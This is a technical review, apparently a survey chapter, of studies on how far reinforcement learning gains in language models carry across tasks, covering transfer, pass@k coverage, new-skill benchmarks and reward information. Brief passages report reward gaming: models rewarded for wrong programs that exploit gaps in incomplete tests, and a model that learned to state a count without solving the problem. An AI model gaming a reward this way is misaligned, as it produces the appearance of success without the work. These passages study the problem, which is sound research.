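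These results are evidence against the claim that RL gains are always narrow. Chat training improved performance in mathematics, and mathematics training improved performance in programming. Gains were narrow only when models trained on tasks with a verifier were tested on open-ended conversation, and even then mathematics training raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 25.6 points.

The ranking on conversation benchmarks stayed the same in several checks. Chat training with two smaller reward models scored 54.0% and 53.5% on AlpacaEval 2, still far above the verifier runs. Chat training produced longer responses, but after a correction for length and formatting it still led mathematics training with a verifier on Arena-Hard, 77.0% to 62.8%. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the AlpacaEval 2 scores fell to 21.9% for chat training and 8.9% for mathematics training with a verifier,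 so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

Transfer to science was much less clear. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the score was 43.4% both before and after mathematics training with a verifier. The web run with a verifier, which trained largely on science questions, scored 53.5% after five passes and 38.9% after 15. With swings that large, the test is too noisy to show whether RL helped. RL may still do little for questions that depend on knowledge, a possibility raised by the medical and legal results of Hu and colleagues.

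Yin and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training. A model trained on half mathematics and half chat prompts, using the reward model for both, scored 78.6% on MATH500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval 2, so it kept most of both gains. Training first on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat gave the highest MATH500 score of the 4-billion-parameter runs, 83.2%, but an AlpacaEval 2 score of 48.8%. In the opposite order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2% to 52.2%. Each sequence used twice as much training as a single run, which may explain part of the high MATH500 score.

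### Learning to give an answer

A model that has only been pre-trained can improve in every field just by learning to finish its answers, so some of this transfer may not come from better reasoning. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training with a verifier.

The programming scores were especially sensitive to this. The model's HumanEval score fell from 58.5% to 7.3% after one pass through the mathematics problems, then rose to 81.1% after five passes. The model is very unlikely to have lost and regained its programming ability within 20 updates. Yin and colleagues attribute the scores after one pass mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format.

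Results from a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, support the same conclusion. It is twice as large as the 4-billion-parameter model but scored only 32.9% on HumanEval before RL. After mathematics training, it scored 87.2%. On MBPP, another programming test, its score before RL rose from 9.8% to 43.1% when the researchers only converted written-out codes for line breaks and tabs into the actual characters.

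The evidence of improved reasoning is better for mathematics. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH500 and found that the base model gave a correct but badly formatted answer on only 1.8% of problems. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% in the four runs they checked. But they counted a response as a reasoning error if it repeated a phrase endlessly or just restated the problem, so learning to produce a normal answer could also explain part of that fall.

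With only 1,000 chat prompts and 15 updates, the model already scored 83.5% on HumanEval and 76.4% on MATH500. With 5,000 prompts and 60 updates, its HumanEval score was about the same and its MATH500 score was 2.8 points higher, while its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.8% to 61.2%. Since the programming gain appeared after just 15 updates on chat requests, it is more likely to come from skills the model already had than from new ones.

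Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training. Training it on mathematics with a verifier added 1.8 points on HumanEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.4 and 25.6 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training it on chat with a reward model still raised its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 45.9%.

The Llama model is smaller and comes from another family, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction training. But the result fits the survey by Hu and colleagues, who started from models that could already follow instructions and found little transfer. Both families need a reward model for conversation, but only the Qwen models show the large transfer from mathematics to programming.

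### Four specialists in each other's fields

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also compares specialist models that differ only in their training field. The lower bound on accuracy exceeded the base model's accuracy in nine of twelve pairings.

The bound is the measured accuracy minus a safety margin for the luck of the draw:

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

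Here m is the number of test problems, n is the number of attempts at each, and δ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. The margin can be this simple because the researchers fixed each specialist before they drew the test problems from the other field. With 4,096 problems, 64 attempts at each and a 5% chance of error, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points.

The base model's accuracy has no such margin subtracted, so the comparison slightly understates the specialists' relative performance. In the worst pairing, SQL to mathematics, the bound was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy, so the specialist's measured accuracy must have been only about 1.6 points below it. Nine is therefore a conservative count of the improvements, and none of the twelve pairings shows serious harm.

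The best pairing, mathematics to general reasoning, has a different weakness, because the general-reasoning test accepts only answers that the model puts in a box, as the mathematics training also required. A mathematics specialist could gain many points just by boxing its answers more reliably. Text-to-SQL uses a different format, in which the model may query a database for several turns and must enclose its final query in special tags. On that test, no specialist from another field had a bound above 13%, while the SQL specialist's bound was about 50 points above the base model's accuracy.

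The specialists were also unusually small modifications of the base model, Qwen3.5-4B. In each field, the researchers first trained a full-sized teacher with RL, then trained a student to imitate it by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each limited to five possible values. These changes fit into about one kilobyte, yet the students kept between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy. A kilobyte can't hold many new facts about law or medicine, so most of what the students gained must have drawn on knowledge already in the base model.

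### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent works over many turns, choosing each action after reading the result of the last, whereas a mathematics problem or a chat request takes a single response. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents with GRPO in five environments: WebShop, a simulated shopping site; SearchQA, a question-answering task with a search engine; TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items; ALFWorld, a simulated household; and BabyAI, a grid of rooms and objects. The agents were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

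Within one environment, training on easy tasks greatly improved performance on hard ones. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks by how often the 7-billion-parameter model solved them before RL. On the hard WebShop tasks, the model scored 17.4% before training, 77.5% after training on the easy tasks and 81.4% after training on the hard ones. The gain was smaller on hard SearchQA questions, where the score rose from 10.4% to 21.1% after training on easy questions and to 27.0% after training on hard ones.

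Training on easy tasks sometimes helped the smaller agent more than training on hard ones. It solved 2.3% of the hard TextCraft tasks before training, 42.2% after training on hard tasks, 49.4% after training on easy ones, and 52.9% after training on easy tasks and then hard ones. Hard tasks alone may have helped less because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. At a success rate of 2.3%, that happens in about 83% of groups of eight.

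Transfer between environments was much weaker. The table shows the average scores of the 7-billion-parameter agent, in per cent, after training in each environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
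| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The agent gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. For the 3-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 50.7 and 3.3. The larger agent improved in 15 of the 20 pairings of a training environment with an unseen one, but the average gain in unseen environments was less than a tenth of the gain from direct practice.

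Transfer was strongest between similar environments. Training on SearchQA raised the larger agent's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. In one case Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained agent pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search box and got a page of irrelevant products, while the SearchQA-trained agent searched for the key details and found the right product. Transfer to ALFWorld was harder. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, so an agent with the wrong habits gets no hint about how to correct them.

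The worst result came after training on BabyAI, when the larger agent's WebShop score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at each turn, and Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on the list. That can't fully explain the drop, because the smaller agent's WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after the same training. On ALFWorld, the smaller agent's score instead fell from 13.2% to 4.5%, while the larger agent's rose slightly. Each pairing had only one training run, so it is hard to know how much of these changes is due to chance.

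Xi and colleagues then trained the larger agent a second time in a different environment, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. They report minimal forgetting, with the score in the first environment falling by 2.0 points on average. But when the first environment was TextCraft, the agent's score there fell after training in any of the others, and it dropped from 80.9% to 71.6% after SearchQA. An agent trained first on ALFWorld and then on BabyAI lost 6.4 points on ALFWorld.

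They also say that sequential training matches or exceeds single-environment training in the second environment, but in their full results, earlier training in a different environment did not usually give the agent a lasting advantage. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the agent did worse in the second environment than an agent trained only there, and the average difference across all pairs was −2.3 points.

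Scores in the two training environments can also fail to reflect losses elsewhere. After training on ALFWorld, the agent scored 72.9% on BabyAI, which it had not trained on. After further training on WebShop, it scored about 50% on BabyAI, below the 67.0% it had scored before any RL.

### From one programming benchmark to another

Similarity between tasks doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on one collection of programming problems and tested it on others. The reward came only from public tests, the small set of example inputs and outputs available with each problem. On CodeContests, 20.7% of the untrained model's programs that passed these tests were incorrect.

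The table gives pass@16 in per cent.

| Tested on | Before RL | RL on CodeContests | RL on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 41.2 | 43.8 | 39.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.4 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| TACO | 13.6 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| CodeForces | 22.9 | 24.6 | 22.5 |

Each model's score rose by about two points on the benchmark it trained on. Scores on the other benchmarks fell in five of six cases, each time by less than two points. The exception was CodeForces, where the score rose by 1.7 points after training on CodeContests. GRPO therefore did little harm, but its gains usually did not carry over, even to problems of the same general kind.

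These results seem to contradict the large programming gains that Yin and colleagues obtained from mathematics training. The number of attempts may partly explain the difference. Their HumanEval scores counted one attempt per problem, so every badly formatted program lowered the score. With 16 attempts, one well-formed solution is enough, so a model gains less from learning to format its answers correctly. On CodeContests, the GRPO model improved from 25.0% to 37.2% at pass@1, a far larger gain than at pass@16. The transfer test at pass@16 could therefore miss an improvement in single-attempt accuracy on the other benchmarks.

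Xu and colleagues attribute the narrow result to incomplete tests, since GRPO rewards any program that passes, including wrong ones that exploit gaps in the tests. Their algorithm learns only from programs that fail, which are certain to be wrong. With the same model and training problems, it improved scores on every unseen benchmark and raised the average from 23.7% to 29.5% after training on CodeContests. An older method that gives most of its weight to failures also improved scores on all of them. The narrow gains on these benchmarks therefore result from how GRPO uses an incomplete reward, and RL on the same problems can produce broader gains.

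### Gains from random rewards

The heavy use of Qwen models makes the positive results harder to interpret. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that random or wrong rewards also raised some Qwen models' scores. A random reward contains no information about which attempts are correct, so a model can't learn how to solve the problems from it. The gain must come from something else, such as the model more often using a style of answer it already had. Researchers need a control run with random rewards to find out how much of a Qwen model's gain comes from the reward.

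This objection applies most strongly to the mathematics and programming gains that Yin and colleagues report, because their experiment had no such control. Scores in those two fields were nearly the same whichever prompts and reward they used. Yin and colleagues interpret this as transfer between fields, but the same pattern would appear if almost any RL run brought out abilities that Qwen3-4B-Base already had. The small gains with the Llama model make this second explanation harder to dismiss. Huan and colleagues' favourable result for RL on mathematics has a similar weakness, because it also came from a Qwen base model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

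The differences in conversation are easier to attribute to the training tasks. The chat run scored 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and the mathematics run scored 34.3%, although both used the same reward model, base model, algorithm and number of updates. A gain that any reward would produce should appear in both runs, so it can't explain the gap between them.

The main result of Xi and colleagues holds up under the same reasoning. An agent trained on WebShop scored 86.5% there, while agents trained elsewhere scored between 10.3% and 47.1%, so most of the gain depended on practice in that environment. The average gain of 3.4 points in unseen environments is less certain, because the larger agent improved on BabyAI after training in any of the other four environments, which could be transfer or a general effect of RL on this model. The mathematics specialist was also trained from a Qwen model, and its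 25.9-point advantage in general reasoning needs a random-reward control and a check on answer format.

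## Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones more frequent

Qwen models gain so much from so little RL that the training may only bring out abilities they already had. To test this, researchers sample a base model and its RL-trained version many times on the same problems and count how many problems each solves at least once. If the trained model solves problems that the base model keeps failing, RL has probably added an ability, but if the base model solves just as many, RL has probably only made correct answers more frequent.

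### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves problem A in half of its attempts and problem B in 2% of them. After RL, it solves A in 95% of its attempts and never solves B.

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| After RL | 95% | 0% | 0.475 | 0.50 |

Since the example fixes the success rates, pass@N for a problem is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the success rate. In 100 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of solving B, so its average pass@100 is 0.93. The trained model's average never exceeds 0.50, however many attempts it gets. The trained model has the higher average for up to three attempts, and the base model overtakes it at four.

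A model trained with GRPO can stop solving problem B even if no update targets it. About 85% of groups of eight attempts at B contain no success, so they give no training signal. Meanwhile, updates on A and similar problems can make the rare solution to B rarer.

### Higher accuracy with lower coverage

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in almost all their tests. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared RL-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, with the original models. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics problems with images.

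The RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which mixes mathematics with physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. Two other RL-trained models, chosen for their strong results on AIME 2024, also lost their lead as the number of attempts grew.

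The researchers then trained a model themselves on 2,000 mathematics problems. Pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell, so the model solved fewer of its own training problems when given 256 attempts at each. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both models were given many attempts. The trained model's answers were also less varied, and making its sampling more random did not close the gap with the base model.

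Yue and colleagues argue from this that the base model sets the limit of what the RL-trained model can do. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

Their test did detect an added ability in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. The fine-tuned model stayed well above its base model even at large N, so imitating a stronger model had widened the range of problems it could solve. But R1 had itself learned partly through RL, so this comparison doesn't rule out RL producing new methods in a larger model.

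### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, a model can reach the right final answer by luck, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

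One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL with the DAPO algorithm, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. When only final answers counted, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because the exam came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model solved most problems with correct reasoning within a few attempts, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

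Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters to check the reasoning. They ran it several times on each solution, and the AIME result held even when they accepted only solutions that passed every run. But they required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so the check may have excluded some base-model solutions that were sound but brief.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that some correct answers were lucky guesses, and checked some solutions by hand. Among the GSM8K problems that each model solved in less than 5% of its attempts, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 problems below the same threshold, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and four of six for the trained model. The AIME samples are too small to settle the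 matter. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where lucky guesses can't easily explain the results because a program has almost no chance of passing all its tests by accident.

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning although it rewards only answers. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and p the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In a large group, the average advantage of an attempt with correct reasoning is

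(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For an attempt with flawed reasoning, it is −p(α − β)/σ. If α is 0.9, β is 0.3 and p is 0.2, the averages are about +0.97 and −0.24, so correct reasoning becomes more frequent. The proof requires α to be greater than β, and it covers only the training problems. Even on those, flawed reasoning persisted. In a training run of their own, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

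### Two problems with checkable solutions

Nobody has to judge the model's reasoning if a program can check the whole solution. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, chose two problems that can be checked this way. In Activity Scheduling, the model must pick as many activities as possible from a timetable without overlap. In Longest Increasing Subsequence, it must pick as many numbers as possible from a list, keeping their order, so that each is larger than the last. Every example had one best solution. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward for stating the correct number of items, then tested whether it could also name the right ones.

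In scheduling, training slightly reduced coverage when only the final number was scored, but greatly increased it when the whole schedule had to be correct. The final number is never above 16, so the base model got it right at least once in 256 attempts for nearly every example. But it produced the exact schedule for only 14% of the examples, compared with about 64% for the trained model.

On the increasing-subsequence task, RL made the model's counts more reliable, but the model still rarely found the right numbers for the subsequence itself. After a few updates, it stopped writing out its reasoning and just stated a count. Alam and Rastogi conclude that it had learned shortcuts, partly because a simple statistical model could predict its answers from features such as the length of the list. This is weak evidence, because the true answer depends on the same features, so a perfect solver's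 answers would be predictable too. The missing reasoning and the wrong subsequences are better evidence of shortcuts.

The researchers then changed the reward to require the exact items. The model's most common subsequence in 256 attempts was now right for 42% of the examples, up from about 8%. The earlier failure was therefore largely due to the original reward, which the model could get by estimating a number without solving the problem.

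### Problems gained and problems lost

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) disagree with Yue and colleagues. Their paper *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning) reports that longer training widens coverage and keeps the trained model ahead of the base model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out that this happened on tasks where the base model was weak, specifically two-dimensional letter puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* also concedes some loss of coverage and suggests that earlier experiments covered a single field and stopped before the model had explored enough.

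Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on identical mathematics problems and found that pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, rose in some cases and fell in others. Each model trained for 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was higher pass@1 with lower pass@1024, as happened with the Qwen model on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, pass@1024 rose for one model and fell for the other. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests.

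Coverage grew on BoxNet, another Reasoning Gym task. After RL on mathematics, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. The base model solved only about a third of the problems in 1,024 attempts, so its success rate on most of the others must have been around one in a thousand or less. On such a benchmark, RL can raise measured coverage a great deal by making very rare successes slightly more common. Gemma's coverage on BoxNet also rose, even though its pass@1 fell.

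A change in total coverage also hides gains and losses on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some with no success in 256 attempts before RL became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable as training continued. The falling total that Yue and colleagues reported is therefore compatible with real gains on particular problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved but the trained model did not, alongside the usual score.

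The effect of RL also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a model taken from partway through pre-training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When the same model went through SFT first, RL mainly concentrated the model's answers on solutions it could already produce.

### Fewer strategies, and some unseen ones

Coverage measures which problems a model can solve but not how it solves them. To compare strategies, Cheng and colleagues took 16 answers from the Qwen model before RL and 16 after it for each of 240 questions from six benchmarks. A language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped answers that used the same one. For instance, exhaustive search and algebraic simplification count as different strategies, but the same method written in different notation counts as one.

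The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 0.38 to 0.78. One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers whose positions in a list are at least a certain distance apart. The base model used three strategies across its 16 answers, and the trained model used one of them every time.

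But 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers (12.7%) used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster on long lists.

These strategies may not be new to the model. If the base model uses a strategy in 5% of its answers, a sample of 16 will miss it 44% of the time. A second set of 16 base answers would also contain some strategies missing from the first, so the RL model's answers are evidence of something new only if they contain more such strategies than that second set would. The base model also used binary search, a standard technique, on the other question, so RL may have taught it when to use the technique rather than the technique itself. Cheng and colleagues prove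 that a shift between existing strategies can by itself raise or lower coverage.

### Tests built to detect new skills

Public benchmarks mix many kinds of problems, and pre-training data may include similar ones. Two related projects instead generate problems from templates, so researchers can control which problems are used in training and what is new in the test.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 templates for mathematics problems and distinguishes three kinds of generalisation. Exploratory problems require the model to apply a practised method to a harder case, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practising on an octagon. Compositional problems combine two skills that the model practised separately. Transformative problems look familiar but need a different method, because the practised one fails or takes far too long.

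The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time. Exploratory gains were often large, but they could disappear quickly as problems got harder. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the practised difficulty and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On greatest common divisors, training on difficulty levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10% but left level 5 at 3%. Training on levels 1 to 4 did not improve accuracy at level 5 either.

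Gains on compositional problems were weak. The model usually mastered both skills but still failed when a problem required them together. On transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The base model did unusually well on the transformative version of the matrix-rank task, but RL made its performance worse.

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* reports a similar limit on a simpler task, finding the shortest path on a map. Models did well on unseen maps but failed on longer routes. RL made training more stable but did not extend the limits set by the training data.

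Sun, Cao and colleagues obtained the strongest evidence that RL can add abilities the base model lacks. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes programming problems based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for these factories, so no model could have seen it in pre-training. In one family of problems, the program must accept every robot whose tape contains a given sequence of colours and reject the others. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each.

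Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test case, made no progress because every attempt scored the same. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward soon stopped helping, and almost no program passed every case, but it left the model better able to learn. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly. By the end, the model solved every test problem.

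Other approaches worked only sometimes. Training on a related family of pattern-matching problems prepared the model for the target problems, but training on an equally difficult family of number-comparison problems did not. On a harder Manufactoria family, the success rate stayed at zero even when the model received partial credit for passing test cases.

DELTA also tests how far a new skill carries over. The same model practised writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, and after RL it solved 70–85% of problems at the practised difficulty, 50–75% one level up, 15–50% two levels up and under 10% at the hardest level. Unlike in *OMEGA*, it combined skills well, solving 60–70% of problems that joined two separately practised features, such as a moving box and gravity, compared with almost none before RL. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest this is because a programmer can often combine simulations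 by joining pieces of code, whereas mathematics problems need a new line of reasoning. As in *OMEGA*, the model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution.

### What repeated failure proves

A model that fails a problem many times may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is 2%, it will fail 128 times in a row about 8% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, 128 failures rule out only success rates above 2.3%, and 1,024 failures only those above 0.3%. The model might also succeed with a different prompt or if allowed to reason for longer. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples in the prompt, and these models often produced badly formatted or meaningless text.

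The DELTA result is stronger because it covers 100 similar problems. The model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below about one in 4,300. It might still produce a correct program very occasionally, but ordinary GRPO could not learn from successes that rare.

Eventual success is also weak evidence that a model has an ability, because, as Yue and colleagues note, even random tokens would spell out a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts. A claim that a model can solve a problem is therefore meaningful only if it states the number of attempts. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) builds a benchmark from problems that a base model fails within a realistic number of attempts, so any success after RL within that number counts as an expansion of the model's abilities.

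For someone who asks a question once, a rise from one success in a thousand attempts to nine in ten is as useful as a new ability. The distinction matters more for how much RL can improve a model. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, accuracy can't rise above the base model's coverage, and gains must shrink as accuracy approaches it. Trained models may still be some way below that limit. For all six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. To exceed the limit, developers would need better pre-training or a stronger model to imitate, and the second option isn't available for the strongest model.

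If RL can also teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, each improvement can let the model solve somewhat harder problems often enough to learn from them, which raises the limit on what RL can achieve. DELTA shows that this can happen when developers give partial credit or provide suitable easier tasks. Tests make partial credit easy to give for programs, but for a mathematical proof or a legal argument, developers first need a reliable way to score an incomplete solution.

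## Theory of why training on one task changes performance on another

Training a model on mathematics can change its performance on programming, law and conversation because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Theorists have proposed three explanations for why this training helps some tasks and harms others, one based on the small amount of information in a reward, one on how often the model succeeds before training, and one on the strategies that different tasks share.

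### How much information a reward carries

Information theorists measure information in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and a more predictable answer carries less. If a model passes a task with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per attempt. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.01 at 0.1%. The length of the attempt doesn't enter the formula, so a reward for a million tokens of work carries no more information than a reward for a single word.

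In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets per token from reinforcement learning and from next-token prediction. Early in pre-training, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, which is the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Later, when the model can already predict much of the text, Ord estimates that each token adds about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an agent writes a million tokens per attempt at a software task that takes a person about an hour and a half, so it gets less than a millionth of a bit per token.

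The 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or roughly 0.7 megabytes, about which answers were correct. The 14.8 trillion tokens used in pre-training contained about 44 trillion bits, assuming 3 bits per token.

Ord suggests that this scarcity limits the breadth of what a model learns, not its depth. Pre-training text covers thousands of subjects that developers never chose, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, so a model that improved on one benchmark had usually improved in many untested areas too. RL covers only the tasks that developers choose. As those tasks get longer, each reward takes more compute, and Ord expects gains to be increasingly limited to the tasks the model practised. He cites agents that DeepMind trained to play Atari games as a precedent. They reached superhuman scores on single games, but training on one game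 usually made it harder to learn another.

### Scarce information or narrow tasks

Ord's calculation gives an upper limit on what a model can learn from each token, and he acknowledges it may matter less than it seems. A model may not absorb all the information in its pre-training text, and much of that information is worth little to a user, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Developers can also give partial credit, which can carry more than one bit, though Ord doubts a model could use more than a few bits.

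*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author calls its argument speculative, offers a more direct reply. RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand steps, and sometimes brings strong gains in ten. This speed is surprising if RL provides very little information. The post proposes that every bit of reward concerns success at the task, while most of the bits in pre-training are noise to a model learning that task, because they concern details that hardly affect success, such as which of two synonyms comes next.

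As evidence, the blog post cites the finding that SFT on a model's own successful attempts works less well than RL, although SFT has a target at every token. This comparison is weaker than it looks because those targets give SFT no real advantage in information. The model produced the tokens itself, so the only new information is that the attempt succeeded. SFT on successes alone also ignores the failures, which RL uses.

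The one-kilobyte specialists described earlier are better evidence that a small amount of information can improve a model beyond the field it was trained on. Each differed from its base model by about 9,250 bits, less than a five-hundredth of what R1-Zero's rewards could have supplied. They kept most of their teachers' accuracy and usually improved in other fields too, although better answer formatting may explain part of the gains.

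The blog post instead attributes RL's narrow gains to the choice of tasks. Its author argues that neither RL nor pre-training generalises far, and that pre-training only seems to because predicting varied text amounts to practising an enormous number of small tasks. If so, RL on a wider range of tasks should produce wider gains. Adding tasks should help less if the cause is scarce information, because the same few bits must cover all of them. In Yin and colleagues' chat training, a short run on varied requests raised scores in both mathematics and programming. This fits the blog post's explanation better, though the model may mostly have learned to finish its answers.

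A low rate of information doesn't by itself imply diminishing returns. If every bit takes 10,000 times as much compute, so does the same amount of progress, but the curve of progress against the logarithm of compute shifts to the right without changing slope. The slope becomes shallower if the compute needed per bit rises during training, as it does when attempts get longer.

### What pre-training has to provide

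Both sides agree that rewards alone can't teach a model everything. According to the blog post, RL can reach only behaviour a few bits away from what the base model already does. This distance can be measured as the number of bits needed to single out a behaviour, which is log₂(1/p) if the model shows it with probability p. Behaviour that appears once in 1,000 attempts is about 10 bits away, and behaviour that appears once in a million is about 20. At a success rate of one in a million, each reward carries only about 0.00002 bits, so collecting those 20 bits takes around a million attempts.

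Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and RL. They train the model to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want, such as an agent's work, until the model succeeds often enough for RL to improve it further.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, analyse mathematically how pre-training makes later success possible. They study best-of-N sampling, in which a model gives N answers and the reward picks the best one, so the success rate is pass@N. Their main quantity, the coverage profile, is

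Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) is at least N

where x is a question, y is an answer drawn from a reference distribution π, and π̂(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the same answer. Suppose the reference gives a certain proof with probability 0.2 and the model gives it with probability 0.001. The ratio is 200, so the model misses this proof at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000. The profile is the share of answers that the model misses, so a lower value is better, despite the name.

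Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. If the reference gives only correct answers, best-of-N with about N attempts fails on a share of questions within a constant factor of Cov_N.

Real training text also contains wrong answers. Suppose 10% of the answers in the data are correct, and the model misses 1% of all the answers at N = 100. In the worst case, every missed answer is a correct one, so the model misses a tenth of the correct answers. Because only a tenth of the answers in the data are correct, the model needs about 1,000 attempts per question instead of 100, and it still fails on roughly 10% of the questions.

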